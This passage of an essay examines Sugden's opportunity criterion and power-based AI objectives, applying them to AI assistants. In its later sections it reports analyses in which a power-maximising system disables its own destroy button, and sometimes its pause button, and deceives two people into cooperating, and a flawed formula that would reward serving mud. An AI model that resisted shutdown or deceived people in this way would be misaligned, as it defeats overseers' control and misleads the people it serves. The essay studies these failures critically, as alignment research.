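Joe's meta-preferences do not support T1 either. He should want T3 if he identifies with his cautious side and T2 if he identifies with his risk-loving side. Either way, he has to disown one of the two decisions that T1 allows.

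One could also add up the selves' payoffs, giving unhappy Joe a weight of α and happy Joe a weight of 1 − α:

- T1 is worth 0.5α − 1.5(1 − α) = 2α − 1.5
- T2 is worth 2α − 2(1 − α) = 4α − 2
- T3 is worth 0

T2 is best when α is above 0.5, and T3 is best when α is below 0.5. At 0.5 they tie at 0, and T1 is worth −0.5. T1 is not best at any α, because it gives Joe an even chance of the T2 result or a £2 loss, and both selves rate that loss below the T3 result. T1's value is therefore the average of T2's value and a value lower than T3's, so it is always less than the value of the better option out of T2 and T3.

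### Putting T1 first

Sugden still feels that Joe should be free to change his mind if he is willing to pay for it. He proposes that the continuing Joe is whichever self is acting at the time. Joe wanted to buy the ticket when he bought it and wanted to sell it when he sold it. Joe can admit that he bought at a high price and sold at a low one without blaming weakness of will. He values the opportunity to act on whatever preferences he has at the time.

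To turn this into a ranking, Sugden leaves the payoffs aside and considers three outcomes:

- x: Joe has no ticket and has lost no money
- y: Joe has no ticket and has lost £2
- z: Joe has a ticket and has paid £11

One outcome weakly dominates another if each of Joe's potential preferences ranks it at least as high. All of them put x above y, but they disagree about x and z, and about y and z. Sugden's Dominance Extension Rule applies the same idea to menus:

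R ≽* S if and only if, for every v in S, there is some w in R that weakly dominates v

R is strictly better if S does not also weakly dominate R. The rule is stricter than effective freedom because the same w must be at least as good as v under every ranking.

Joe chooses twice, so Sugden writes each tree as a menu of menus. In the first period Joe picks one of the inner menus, and in the second he picks an outcome from it:

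- T1 = {{x}, {y, z}}
- T2 = {{x}, {z}}
- T3 = {{x}}

The rule first compares the inner menus. {y, z} is strictly better than {z}, because happy Joe would rather have y than z. T1 and T2 both contain {x}, but T1 has {y, z} where T2 has only {z}, so T1 is better than T2. T2 is better than T3 because it adds {z}, which unhappy Joe prefers to {x}. So T1, the unconstrained tree, ranks first.

Being able to lose £2 is not valuable in itself. If Joe could choose between x and y in a single step, y would add nothing, because every version of him prefers x. But once he has bought the ticket, he can no longer choose x, and selling the ticket is his only way out.

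Each step is plausible, but the rule doesn't account for their total cost to Joe. Suppose he faces the same problem every week. In a quarter of the weeks, on average, he will be unhappy and then happy, so he will lose £2 about 13 times a year, or about £26 in total. The rule puts T1 first however often this happens. Sugden has shown that someone can coherently prefer T1, but someone else in Joe's position could coherently prefer T3 because of the £26 loss.

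### Should Joe be able to tie his own hands?

Under the dominance rule, a person never gains by losing an option or by being able to give one up. Being able to decide at the start which of the three trees to face would be worth exactly as much to Joe as facing T1. Sugden calls this an inescapable consequence of his view. On this view, the man who pays for an app to lock his phone at night has bought something of no value.

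Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that real people who are uncertain about their future preferences do not reject every form of self-constraint. Sugden relies on the idea of a responsible person, who identifies with all of her own actions, past, present and future, and accepts their consequences. Schubert doubts that such a person is a convincing role model, and proposes instead that people should have opportunities to try out and learn new preferences. Dold and Schubert (2018), in *Toward A Behavioral Foundation of Normative Economics*, are harsher. They describe Sugden's agent as "a faceless being that stumbles through life", and prefer an account in which a person's identity depends on her capacity to learn new preferences and reflect on them.

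In his reply to *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden says that a responsible person can shape her preferences. She may deliberate before she acts, or spend years becoming the kind of person she wants to be, and the preferences she acts on will reflect that effort. Endorsing those preferences in advance only means leaving future decisions to her future self. This answers the charge that she is passive, but it doesn't help someone who expects her future self to decide badly.

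He also doubts that learning new preferences matters most to people. Few people would do their weekly shopping at a niche shop that sells only unusual things they have never tried if they could go to a supermarket that sells everything they normally buy. This is a good objection to replacing opportunity with learning, though not to counting both.

Sugden accepts that some people want outside help to resist harmful and addictive products, and that a contractarian has to take this seriously, but he considers such cases exceptional. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, replies that people often restrict their short-term options to protect their long-term ones. Neither measures how often this happens. Sugden has since conceded that his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) showed "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often people recognise their own problems with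 self-control.

Sugden's earlier work allowed for exceptions. Someone who enjoys alcohol in moderation but knows that it impairs her judgement might support laws that restrict what people can decide while drunk. Sugden suggested treating a preference that a person disavows as if it belonged to someone else, and analysing her problem as a game between two players. This would explain the phone lock. However, a system would first need to know whether the man disavows his wish to read the news, and the criterion was supposed to make such questions unnecessary.

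Sugden's strongest defence is that he is writing about public policy. In a competitive market, some firms will sell locks and others will sell ways to open them, so a lock may work only if the law forbids certain sales. One can doubt that governments should do this and still have no objection to the lock itself. But the defence is much weaker for an AI assistant, because the assistant supplies both the lock and the key. Suppose the man asks his assistant at lunchtime to block the news after eleven, and at midnight he tells it to remove the block. If the assistant obeys, the block was never a lock. If it refuses, it takes away an option he wants at that moment. The opportunity criterion favours obeying him, although he may have asked for the block because he expected to change his mind.

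### Feeling in control

Even people who never want to restrict themselves may care how they come to choose. Dold and Rizzo (2021) object in *The limits of opportunity-only* that Sugden largely neglects personal agency and how context affects choices. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) develop the point in *Taking psychology seriously*, using self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. They accept Sugden's idea of agency as a subjective sense of control over one's actions, but argue that options alone don't produce it and that people also need "agentic capabilities", roughly the skills to handle their options.

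Sugden agrees that feeling competent and autonomous contributes to most people's well-being. But he compares this feeling to health, which is also good for people and can be pursued by choosing among their options. For example, someone might take a job with more interesting challenges over one with better pay. An economist who recommends giving people a wider choice of jobs doesn't have to advise them on which job would do most for their sense of agency.

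This is a fair division of labour for an economist, but an assistant both gives its principal options and decides how to present them. The music platform that steers a listener towards a distracting singer can keep every calm song in its catalogue, so by Sugden's criterion she has lost nothing. She may even feel in control, in which case a purely subjective idea of agency won't reveal the problem either.

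Sugden's critics have a weaker case when they say that large menus overwhelm people. Schubert cites an experiment in which shoppers who could sample 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could sample six. Sugden answers that later research did not replicate the result, and that Amazon and Walmart have done very well by offering enormous ranges. Their success shows that people can cope with large ranges, but both companies also work hard to help customers find things. An assistant that read out all 24 jams would be less helpful than one that mentioned three and offered to list the rest, even though both give access to the same jams.

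Sugden acknowledges two further gaps: self-control, and the way one person's opportunities can directly change another's preferences. Dold and Rizzo imagine a hypermarket opening in a small German town. Sugden adds that it might change its customers' tastes, which might then spread to residents who never shop there. Townspeople might vote to keep the hypermarket out even though they would shop there if it opened, and he does not think either preference has more authority than the other.

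### Can a system rank outcomes after all?

Sugden switched from judging outcomes to judging menus partly because he found no inner rational agent whose ranking economists could recover. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) thinks he gave up too soon. She agrees that people often have no complete ranking of options, but says they do have desires about the options' features, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy or tasty, and combine these into a preference when they have to choose.

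Thoma's view supports a version of Bernheim and Rangel's method, in which an observer sets aside a person's mistaken choices and ranks options only where the remaining choices agree. If a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice, the method ranks any other snack as better for her. If she takes chocolate when it is at the front and a banana when that is at the front, the method doesn't rank the two. Thoma thinks this is right, because the customer's desires may be too imprecise to determine which is better for her.

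This would give an assistant a reason to buy a chocolate bar rather than liquorice when it has to buy one snack, which the opportunity criterion cannot do. Sugden replies that what matters to a person may depend on context just as much as her choices do. She may care more about health when she is in front of the fruit and more about pleasure when she is in front of the cake. If so, the method could make fewer comparisons, but the objection wouldn't apply to a customer who refuses liquorice wherever it is placed.

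Sugden's other worry is that observers will be too quick to find mistakes. He discusses an experiment in which people said how much an investment was worth to them today. Sometimes they saw its final value, and sometimes only its rate of return. For example, $100 that grows to $208 in 15 years is the same investment as $100 that earns 5 per cent a year for 15 years, but someone who doesn't understand compound interest may value it differently under the two descriptions. Bernheim and his coauthors would trust the answer she gives when she sees the final value. Sugden says the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct.

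He is right that a person's ignorance of the mathematics does not prove that her first answer is the better one, but if someone told her that 5 per cent a year meant $208, she might well want to change her second answer. Sugden does not object to corrections that people accept for themselves. Most people would admit that they do not read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. An assistant could likewise show her the $208 and let her decide whether she had made a mistake.

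Like effective freedom, the dominance rule depends on which rankings a designer admits. Suppose she decides that Joe couldn't sensibly have unhappy Joe's taste for risk, and keeps only happy Joe's ranking, x ≻ y ≻ z. The menu {x} then dominates everything else, and the rule treats T1, T2 and T3 as equally good. An assistant could stop Joe from buying lottery tickets, and the rule would not count this as a loss. Fumagalli points out that Sugden himself once saw no way to specify potential preferences without relying on contestable ideas of what is "normal", "reasonable" or "natural".

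Sugden's later work tries to avoid this by defining opportunities without reference to preferences. But that brings back set inclusion, which can seldom compare two menus. Fumagalli also notes that extra options can harm people who are dealing with one another. For example, giving both sides of a cooperative arrangement the option to cheat can leave both worse off. He concludes that opportunity is no better a foundation for welfare economics than informed preferences, which he grants also have serious problems.

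### An assistant that protects menus

The criterion works fairly well as a rule about what an assistant must not do. It forbids Joe's assistant from hiding the button for selling his ticket, and from cancelling his order because he seems unhappy. It also shows which options an assistant can safely leave out. For example, a customer loses nothing of value if the assistant leaves out the more expensive of two otherwise identical energy tariffs.

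Sometimes the rule helps an assistant prevent a loss. Suppose Joe asks for a ticket, and his assistant knows that the lottery will keep selling them at £11 until the draw. It could hold the order until the next period and let him cancel for free. His choices would then be {{x}, {x, z}}, which the dominance rule ranks strictly above T1, because he can leave with x instead of y. The plan is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 instead of 0.5 by unhappy Joe's standards, and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 instead of −1.5 by happy Joe's. Both selves gain, and nobody has stopped Joe from doing anything. An assistant that follows the criterion therefore has a reason to look for refunds, trial periods and orders it can place later.

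But the assistant can't always wait. When it has to buy the ingredients for Jane's dinner at 11:00, the criterion helps no more than effective freedom would, because some of her potential preferences favor pasta and others favor chicken. It also doesn't help the cafeteria manager decide which food to put at the front of the counter, because both displays contain the same food. An assistant has to make decisions like these all day, whenever it drafts an email, books a table or ranks search results.

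If tickets are on sale only in the first period, Joe's assistant can't hold the order, but it can warn him that he has an even chance of selling at a loss. The warning wouldn't change his options, so the dominance rule gives the assistant no reason to give or withhold it. If Joe hears the warning and buys anyway, many people would let him risk £2. But suppose he moves his retirement savings in and out of shares whenever his mood changes, and loses a tenth of them each time he moves out and back. The dominance rule would still rank the unconstrained tree first, so it would give the assistant no reason to stop him.

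## How have possible goals been built into objectives for AI systems?

A household robot can infer that a locked door stops its principal from reaching either the kitchen or the garden, even if it can't infer which one she wants to go to. Several AI researchers have tried to turn this observation into an objective, the quantity that a system is designed to maximize. The system protects its principal's ability to reach many goals that she might have, without guessing which one she has now.

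This resembles Sugden's opportunity criterion. But the criterion leaves many pairs of menus unranked, and a system that plans ahead needs a score for every situation it might bring about. To produce these scores, the researchers have to specify what counts as a goal and how good people are at achieving their goals.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. It comes from information theory and treats a person's actions as messages that she sends into the world. Her empowerment is the largest amount of information that the resulting state can carry about what she did:

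E = max I(A; S)

Here A is her action, S is the state that follows, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum covers every way she could choose among her actions. Someone with eight buttons that reliably do eight different things has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all the buttons do the same thing, she has none.

Empowerment needs no list of goals, but it doesn't account for whether she can use her options. If the eight buttons are unlabelled, her empowerment is still 3 bits, even though she doesn't know which one to press. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) add that empowerment is hard to compute and propose a different measure.

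### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as every state in which she is at the concert. For each possible goal g, the system estimates V(g), the probability that she would reach it if she had it, with later success counting slightly less. Her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. If she could reach any one of k goals for certain, W would be log₂ k. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (they use 2), which makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones.

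Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and its owner wants one of them:

| What the robot does | V(A) | V(B) | Sum of squares | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels two buttons and commits itself to obeying them | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Does A without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Offers two unlabelled buttons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |

The robot does best by labelling the buttons, and it never has to guess which task she wants. (The first row assumes that she always presses the right one.)

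To estimate V(g), the system needs a model of how the person would act if g were her goal. In Heitzig and Potham's model, she follows a habit or social norm some of the time, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with random slips. She also expects the system to take the least helpful action it hasn't ruled out. They don't claim that this is realistic, but it gives the system a reason to make commitments, because only commitments change what she expects. The system uses this pessimism only to predict her actions, then calculates her real chances of reaching g from what it plans to do.

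Because people slip, more options can mean less power. Take the shop with 24 jams, and suppose that each jam is a separate goal and that a shopper is 13 times as likely to pick the jam she wants as any particular other one:

| Jams on offer | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Sum of squares | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 per cent | 3.13 | 1.65 bits |
| 12 | 54 per cent | 3.52 | 1.82 bits |
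| 24 | 36 per cent | 3.13 | 1.65 bits |

The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. Here that gives 12. By Sugden's criterion, removing half of the 24 jams could never help her.

The measure can also explain why a man might pay for an app that locks his phone at night, even though the app has no value under Sugden's dominance rule. Suppose his habit is so strong that he reads the news on 25 of every 30 nights when he wants to sleep, and on every night when he wants to read. The sum over his two goals is 1² + (1/6)² = 1.03, so he has 0.04 bits of power. If he can set the lock at lunchtime whenever he wants an early night, he is certain to achieve whichever goal he has, and he has 1 bit.

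But this assumes he reads even when he wants to sleep. If he reads only when he wants to read, he already has 1 bit and the lock adds nothing. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Heitzig and Potham no longer need to know a person's reward function, but they still need to know the person's planner, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal either.

A system that is wrong about the planner, and underestimates how often its principal gets what she wants, could have a reason to take choices away from her. Someone who chooses between two options and gets the one she wants with probability p has log₂(2p²) bits of power, which is negative when p is below about 71 per cent. Giving her one of the options without asking would then raise her power to 0 bits.

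### Other people and the future

A system that affects several people has to combine their power into one score. If X is the sum inside the logarithm for each person, Heitzig and Potham use

U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

where this sum covers people. A higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people who each have a choice between two certain outcomes contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the system takes away one person's choice, her term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however much power the other person gains. So the system can't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving more options to the other.

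The protection weakens in larger groups. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that it holds against gains to k other people, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person. Raising two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each would outweigh the loss. Protecting someone's last choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the system would then focus almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

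The system adds up U over future moments, giving later ones less weight. Setting η above 1 makes it prefer steady power to a shortage now and plenty later.

### Soft maximisation and the locked door

Heitzig and Potham don't want the system to push this total as high as it can. Their measure probably misses something important about power, and a system that maximised it fully might sacrifice whatever it misses. They use soft maximisation instead, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

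P(a) ∝ (−Q(a))^−β_r

Q(a) is the expected future score after action a. It is always negative, and closer to zero is better. With β_r = 5, an action with Q(a) = −1 is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen as one with Q(a) = −2.

Soft maximisation has its own danger. Heitzig and Potham point out that if a switch within the system's reach would destroy the world, the system always has some chance of flipping it.

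One test of the objective used a small simulated grid containing one robot and one simulated person. A locked door that the person could not open stood between her and her goal square. The robot had no information about which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

The robot had worked out several useful steps without any reward for helping with a particular goal. But the task was easy for this approach, because opening the door helped with many goals and hindered none. Sugden's criterion would also have favored opening it. With only one person in the grid, the experiment also couldn't test how the system would share power between people.

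### What the 2026 version predicts

The later paper's main addition is a set of axioms from which Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formulas. Designers now supply the model of human behaviour, and another parameter controls how strongly the system avoids uncertainty about people's future power. The paper contains no new simulation.

The derivation makes the assumptions easier to examine. One axiom is that a person gains power when some of her chance of reaching one goal is moved to another that she is already more likely to reach. Suppose she could reach either of two goals with probability 65 per cent, and the system changes this to 85 per cent for the first and 45 per cent for the second. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.845 to 0.925. But if she wants the second goal, she has lost almost a third of her chance of reaching it. Someone who thought that a system should treat her possible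 goals evenly when it has no information about which one she has could reasonably reject the axiom.

Several of the paper's predictions are attractive. The system would sometimes ask for confirmation, for example. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives her a discounted chance of success of 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. So it asks once. (Their 2025 paper predicted two confirmations because it left out the delay in the final, successful round.)

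Heitzig and Potham's prediction about off switches is less reassuring. They consider a system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most of the conditions they examine, the system keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. In one calculation, a person has a power of 100 with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if the chance of her pressing it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

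So the system would disable the button for people likely to use it, even though someone who keeps pausing a system may have noticed something wrong with it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want a system to accept shutdown without resistance. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction from people, and the power objective doesn't produce it here.

Increasing people's power can also involve deceiving them. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, two people decide whether to cooperate:

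| | Chance that the first reaches her goal | Chance that the second reaches his goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each does best by cooperating if the other refuses, and by refusing if the other cooperates. A system could make each believe the other will refuse. Both would then cooperate, and the system would score higher than if only one did. Heitzig and Potham say such effects aren't clearly undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total power, but suggest a penalty to discourage lying. Many people would object to the lie even if it improved their chances.

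### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured a slightly different quantity, namely how much it matters that a principal's actions come from her own values. Potham and Harms proposed using a formal measure of this kind as a reward when training AI systems.

The calculation starts with a fixed distribution over values that the principal might have held, in which simpler values are more likely. It draws two sets of values, v and v′, and compares two cases:

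power = average v(outcome if she acts on v) − average v(outcome if she acts on v′)

In both cases, everything except her action responds as if her values were v′, so the system gets no credit for reading her wishes from her face and ignoring what she does.

Harms illustrates this with a queen called Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered only 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other foods at random, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Orders based on random values would get her 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference, about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, it rises to about 57. But if the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite food whatever she orders, her power is zero, because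 her orders don't affect what she gets.

A reader objected that if pizza is the easiest food to provide, the system might manipulate the principal into ordering it. Harms replied that if she orders pizza whatever her values are, the two averages are equal and her power is zero, so the system gains nothing by forcing her order.

The measure survives this objection but has a worse problem, which Harms discovered later. A system can increase the difference by making the second average lower. Suppose that half of the possible values favour pizza and half favour cake. A favourite is worth 1, the other food 0, and a plate of mud −1:

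| System | Average if she acts on v | Average if she acts on v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves whatever she orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves her order if it conflicts with her values, and mud if it matches them | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The second system scores higher, but it would nearly always serve mud in real life, because people usually order what they want. Harms now says his formula would encourage an AI system to ruin the universe, and he would keep it only as a cautionary tale. He considered dropping the subtracted average, but worried that a system might then serve the most typical values whenever its instructions were ambiguous. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising target.

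The error doesn't affect Heitzig and Potham's measure, which doesn't subtract anything of this kind. But the people who read Harms's work didn't notice it, which is a good reason to take seriously Heitzig and Potham's call for independent attempts to break their measure.

Harms also addressed a problem that Heitzig and Potham's measure leaves open. A measure based on possible values does not change when a person's actual values do, so a system could alter what she wants without reducing her power. Harms tried to prevent this by penalising any difference between the values she would have with the system's influence and without it. He acknowledged that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Heitzig and Potham include no such penalty and deliberately leave her actual goals out of their measure.

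### Keeping options open as a fallback

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give options a smaller role. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, according to its best estimate, subject to five constraints. Four limit conflict between her preferences, later regret, the system's influence on what she wants, and factual errors in her beliefs. Under the fifth, when its estimates of her preferences are uncertain, in conflict or unstable, the system should favour preserving her future options over committing to an objective that may be wrong.

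This suits Jane's assistant, which can buy both pasta and chicken while it is unsure what she will want. Once it has good evidence that she wants pasta, it can stop buying chicken. A system that always maximised her power would have no such reason to stop.

Kanwal and Tran give formulas for the other four constraints but not for this one. A designer would still have to decide how uncertain the system must be before options take priority, and how much well-being it should give up to preserve them. Kanwal and Tran do say that preserving options in the outside world isn't enough, because the system could leave them all open while narrowing what the person believes or is able to want.

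The fallback also works only if the system detects the problem. If it had seen only Alan's consistent prices for the noise, it might be confident in its estimate and never switch to protecting his options.

### Which goals count, and for how much?

Leaving out a person's actual goal makes the list of possible goals more important. In the example of the evening out, an assistant can hold tickets for both a concert and a dinner, or for a film. If each event counts as one goal, the concert and dinner tickets give its principal 1 bit of power and the film ticket gives her 0. But if the cinema has unreserved seats and a designer lists "see the film from the front", "from the middle" and "from the back" as separate goals, the film ticket gives her log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The assistant then chooses the film, although nothing about the evening has changed.

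Heitzig and Potham recognise that this kind of choice could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest, as one alternative, treating every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal. This removes the need for a separate list of goals, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. A model that distinguishes cinema seats but not restaurant tables would still favour the film.

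They also hope that designers could derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. That would avoid collecting data on each person, but the list might leave out unusual goals. A principal who wanted to spend the evening counting moths might get no help, and the measure would not show the loss.

Giving goals different weights would help when some are more plausible than others. Suppose the film has weight p and the concert and dinner share the rest. With ζ = 2 and certain outcomes, the film is chosen only if p is above 50 per cent. Arrow's rule favoured the film above about 23 per cent because it also counted a good second choice, whereas here a goal is either reached or not. A designer could add broader goals such as "concert or film", but would then have to decide how much weight to give them.

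Weights also matter when the system has to choose for someone. If Jane's assistant can buy only one dish, pasta and chicken each give her 0 bits when they have equal weight, so the objective doesn't favour either. She might simply want a decent dinner, and counting the meals she could have wanted doesn't help the assistant choose one.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could start with no view about a person's goals and adjust the weights as it learns. Depending on how fast it learned, it would behave more like an assistant that pursues her inferred goals or more like a system that protects her power. This seems more useful than ignoring everything she says and does. But the system would have to infer the weights from her behaviour, and if it learned from Alan this way, it could put most of the weight on the goal of being paid $3.55.

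## Why does the target need a standard of reasonable choice?

Ruth is 44 and has a secure job with a good pension in a city council's planning office. A friend has offered her a share in a boatbuilding workshop. It would take £30,000 of her savings, and she thinks the business has about an even chance of closing within three years. For six years she has told people that she wants to build boats. On Sunday evenings she is ready to leave the council, but by Tuesday she is usually glad of the salary. Once, after a row with her manager, she dictated a letter resigning with immediate effect, though she had no other work arranged.

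Her AI assistant will affect what happens even if she never asks for its advice. It can put the workshop's accounts at the top of her morning reading or at the bottom, and it can remind her of the council's deadline for applying to go part-time or let the date pass. If it aims at what she would reasonably choose, it needs a standard for "reasonably". The argument for this has four steps:

1. Ruth's actual preferences conflict, so they do not give the assistant a single target.
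2. If the assistant treats every ranking she could possibly have as equally admissible, it can say almost nothing about which options are better.
3. To say more, it has to exclude some rankings or give some of them less weight.
4. A rule for excluding or weighting rankings, if its designers can justify it to Ruth, is a view about which choices are reasonable.

Researchers seldom state such a view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, selected from 576 that cite four influential papers. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

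### Does the argument hold?

Preferences conflict less often than it may seem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people are usually willing to trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip. A single score for each option may be good enough for these choices. The argument applies to choices like Ruth's, where the person has not settled how to weigh one thing against another.

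Some economists would deny that Ruth has conflicting preferences. If her preferences are whatever her choices reveal, she prefers the council, because she goes to work there every morning. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, points out that under this definition, someone who smokes while insisting that she would rather be healthy has no conflict, because only the smoking counts. The definition also implies that someone who chooses in a circle, as Tom does with fruit, has no preferences among those options, which is not irrational. So it removes Tom's conflict but leaves his assistant without a target. Ruth's assistant would still have a target, but only because the definition ignores what she has said about boats for six years.

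The second step is to count the possible rankings. Suppose Ruth has four options: keep the job, join the workshop, go part-time and help at the workshop at weekends, or resign with no plan. There are 24 ways to rank them without ties, and six pairs to compare. If all 24 rankings are admissible, they disagree about every pair. Far fewer rankings can have the same effect, as the third ranking did in the example of the evening out. The assistant could still infer that a year's unpaid leave would be valuable, because it would let Ruth try the workshop and keep the job, but it could not infer whether she should send the resignation letter.

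Now suppose a designer excludes all rankings except those that put resigning with no plan last. The six that remain agree on three of the six pairs, because they all place the other three options above resigning with no plan. This gives the assistant a reason to ask Ruth whether she would rather wait until morning to send the letter. The assistant has learned nothing new about her, so the designer has to be able to defend the exclusion.

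### Could probability do the weighting?

The assistant could keep every ranking and weight each by its estimated probability of being Ruth's. Rankings that favor resigning with no plan would then get little weight because she has rarely wanted to do that, and nobody would have to call it unreasonable.

This works when there is a definite fact to predict. If Jane eats at seven, her assistant can estimate what she will want at seven. The designer has still decided that this matters more than what Jane wanted at 10:00, but few people would object. Ruth's career choice has no set time like this. If the assistant checked her wishes at random moments in the week, it might find that she favours the job 70 per cent of the time, but if it counted only weekends, when she has time to think, it might find that she favours the workshop 70 per cent of the time. Both figures could be accurate, and probability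 theory doesn't determine which one to use.

Considering future preferences does not help much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future "time-slices". Someone would have to decide how to weight the slices, and the method ignores what makes them one person. Ruth's future preferences also depend on what she does now. People often grow attached to the lives they have, so suppose she has an 80 per cent chance of being glad she joined the workshop if she joins it, and the same chance of being glad she kept her job if she keeps it. Her predicted approval then supports both options equally. An assistant might raise the first figure to 90 per cent by showing her pictures of boats every morning, but that would hardly show that she should join the workshop.

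Weighting by probability also gives the most weight to whatever is most common, regardless of its source. *Full-Stack Alignment* observes that preferences mix a person's values with impulses, addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. If Ruth stays at the council mainly because her brother sneers at manual work, the ranking that puts the council job first may well be the most likely one. A designer who wants to discount that ranking needs a reason that doesn't depend on its probability.

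So the assistant needs probabilities, but somebody first has to decide what it should predict.

The final step is open to a different objection. A designer could choose a rule for convenience, such as "follow the most recent preference", without thinking it shows what is reasonable. But under this rule the assistant would have sent Ruth's letter. If she asked why one bad afternoon had counted for more than six years, the designer's convenience would be a poor reason, because the system was supposed to be acting for her. The argument covers only rules that designers are prepared to justify to the person concerned, but an assistant shouldn't use any other kind.

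*Full-Stack Alignment* supports this step by pointing out that existing filters, such as purification and full information, all rely on a view from outside the preferences. Choosing which comparisons to ask about also requires such a view, because there are infinitely many. An assistant that asks Ruth whether she would build boats for half her present pay assumes that pay matters more than the colour of the workshop door.

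### Consistency and reflection

The least controversial standard is formal consistency, which excludes circular rankings without requiring anyone to judge what Ruth should care about. But all 24 of her possible rankings are consistent, including those that put resigning with no plan first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

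Consistency can also be too strict a standard. If it includes completeness, Ruth has to rank the job against the workshop even if she has no view yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require this. They warn that an AI system with a complete ranking of careers might influence people to choose the ones it ranks highest before they have formed a preference of their own.

The philosopher Gauthier (1986) sets a stronger condition in *Morals by agreement*. He holds that rational choice depends on considered preferences, which involve both what people do and what they say, and rest on adequate experience and reflection. Brandom describes two main ways a preference can fail this test. It may conflict with the person's other preferences, or it may be likely to change when she learns more. Ruth's wish to resign on the spot fails because it was gone by the next morning. Because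 the test uses her own reactions, Ruth mostly determines the result herself.

Her other two wishes have both lasted for years, but they are incompatible, and considered preferences must be compatible. Gauthier's condition therefore doesn't settle the choice between the job and the workshop. Brandom says that someone in this position can't be said to act for reasons until she resolves the conflict. That may describe Ruth accurately, but it doesn't help her assistant decide whether to make the job or the workshop easier for her.

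Someone also has to decide how much experience is enough. Ruth has worked for the council for 20 years and has never run a workshop, and she can find out what running one is like only by taking some of the risk. If the assistant requires experience of both options, neither preference qualifies. If it accepts the experience she has, it may favor the job merely because she knows it better.

Some people would also think Gauthier's condition gives wrong answers. In a passage quoted by the blog Crawl Across the Ocean (2009), he says that prudence is rational for people who on reflection prefer to be prudent, but not for those who don't. If Ruth thought it over carefully and still did not care about being poor at 75, the assistant would have no reason to give her pension any weight. Gauthier accepts this conclusion, though Ruth might reject it when she is 75.

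Gauthier presents his condition as a refinement of the idea that rational people maximise a measure of their preferences, but Brandom argues that it is already a standard for judging preferences. When Ruth says that she would rather build boats and then goes to work at the council, Brandom takes her words to express a commitment to choose in a certain way, because they can't be reporting how she is disposed to choose. She can break this commitment, as she can a promise, although she is also free to change her mind. Reflection then partly means working out which commitments she is entitled to, because nobody can be entitled to two that clash. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, two other contributors to a book of essays on Gauthier also reject his attempt to derive reasons from preferences.

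If Brandom is right, an assistant should not treat Ruth's statements merely as bad predictions of her behaviour, and it should consider more than her preferences. In his example, a bank employee's job obliges him to wear a tie, which may give him a reason to wear one even if he doesn't want to. Similarly, if Ruth has promised to help pay for her daughter's degree, the promise can give her a reason to do so even on days when she would rather forget it.

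### Asking Ruth which preferences should count

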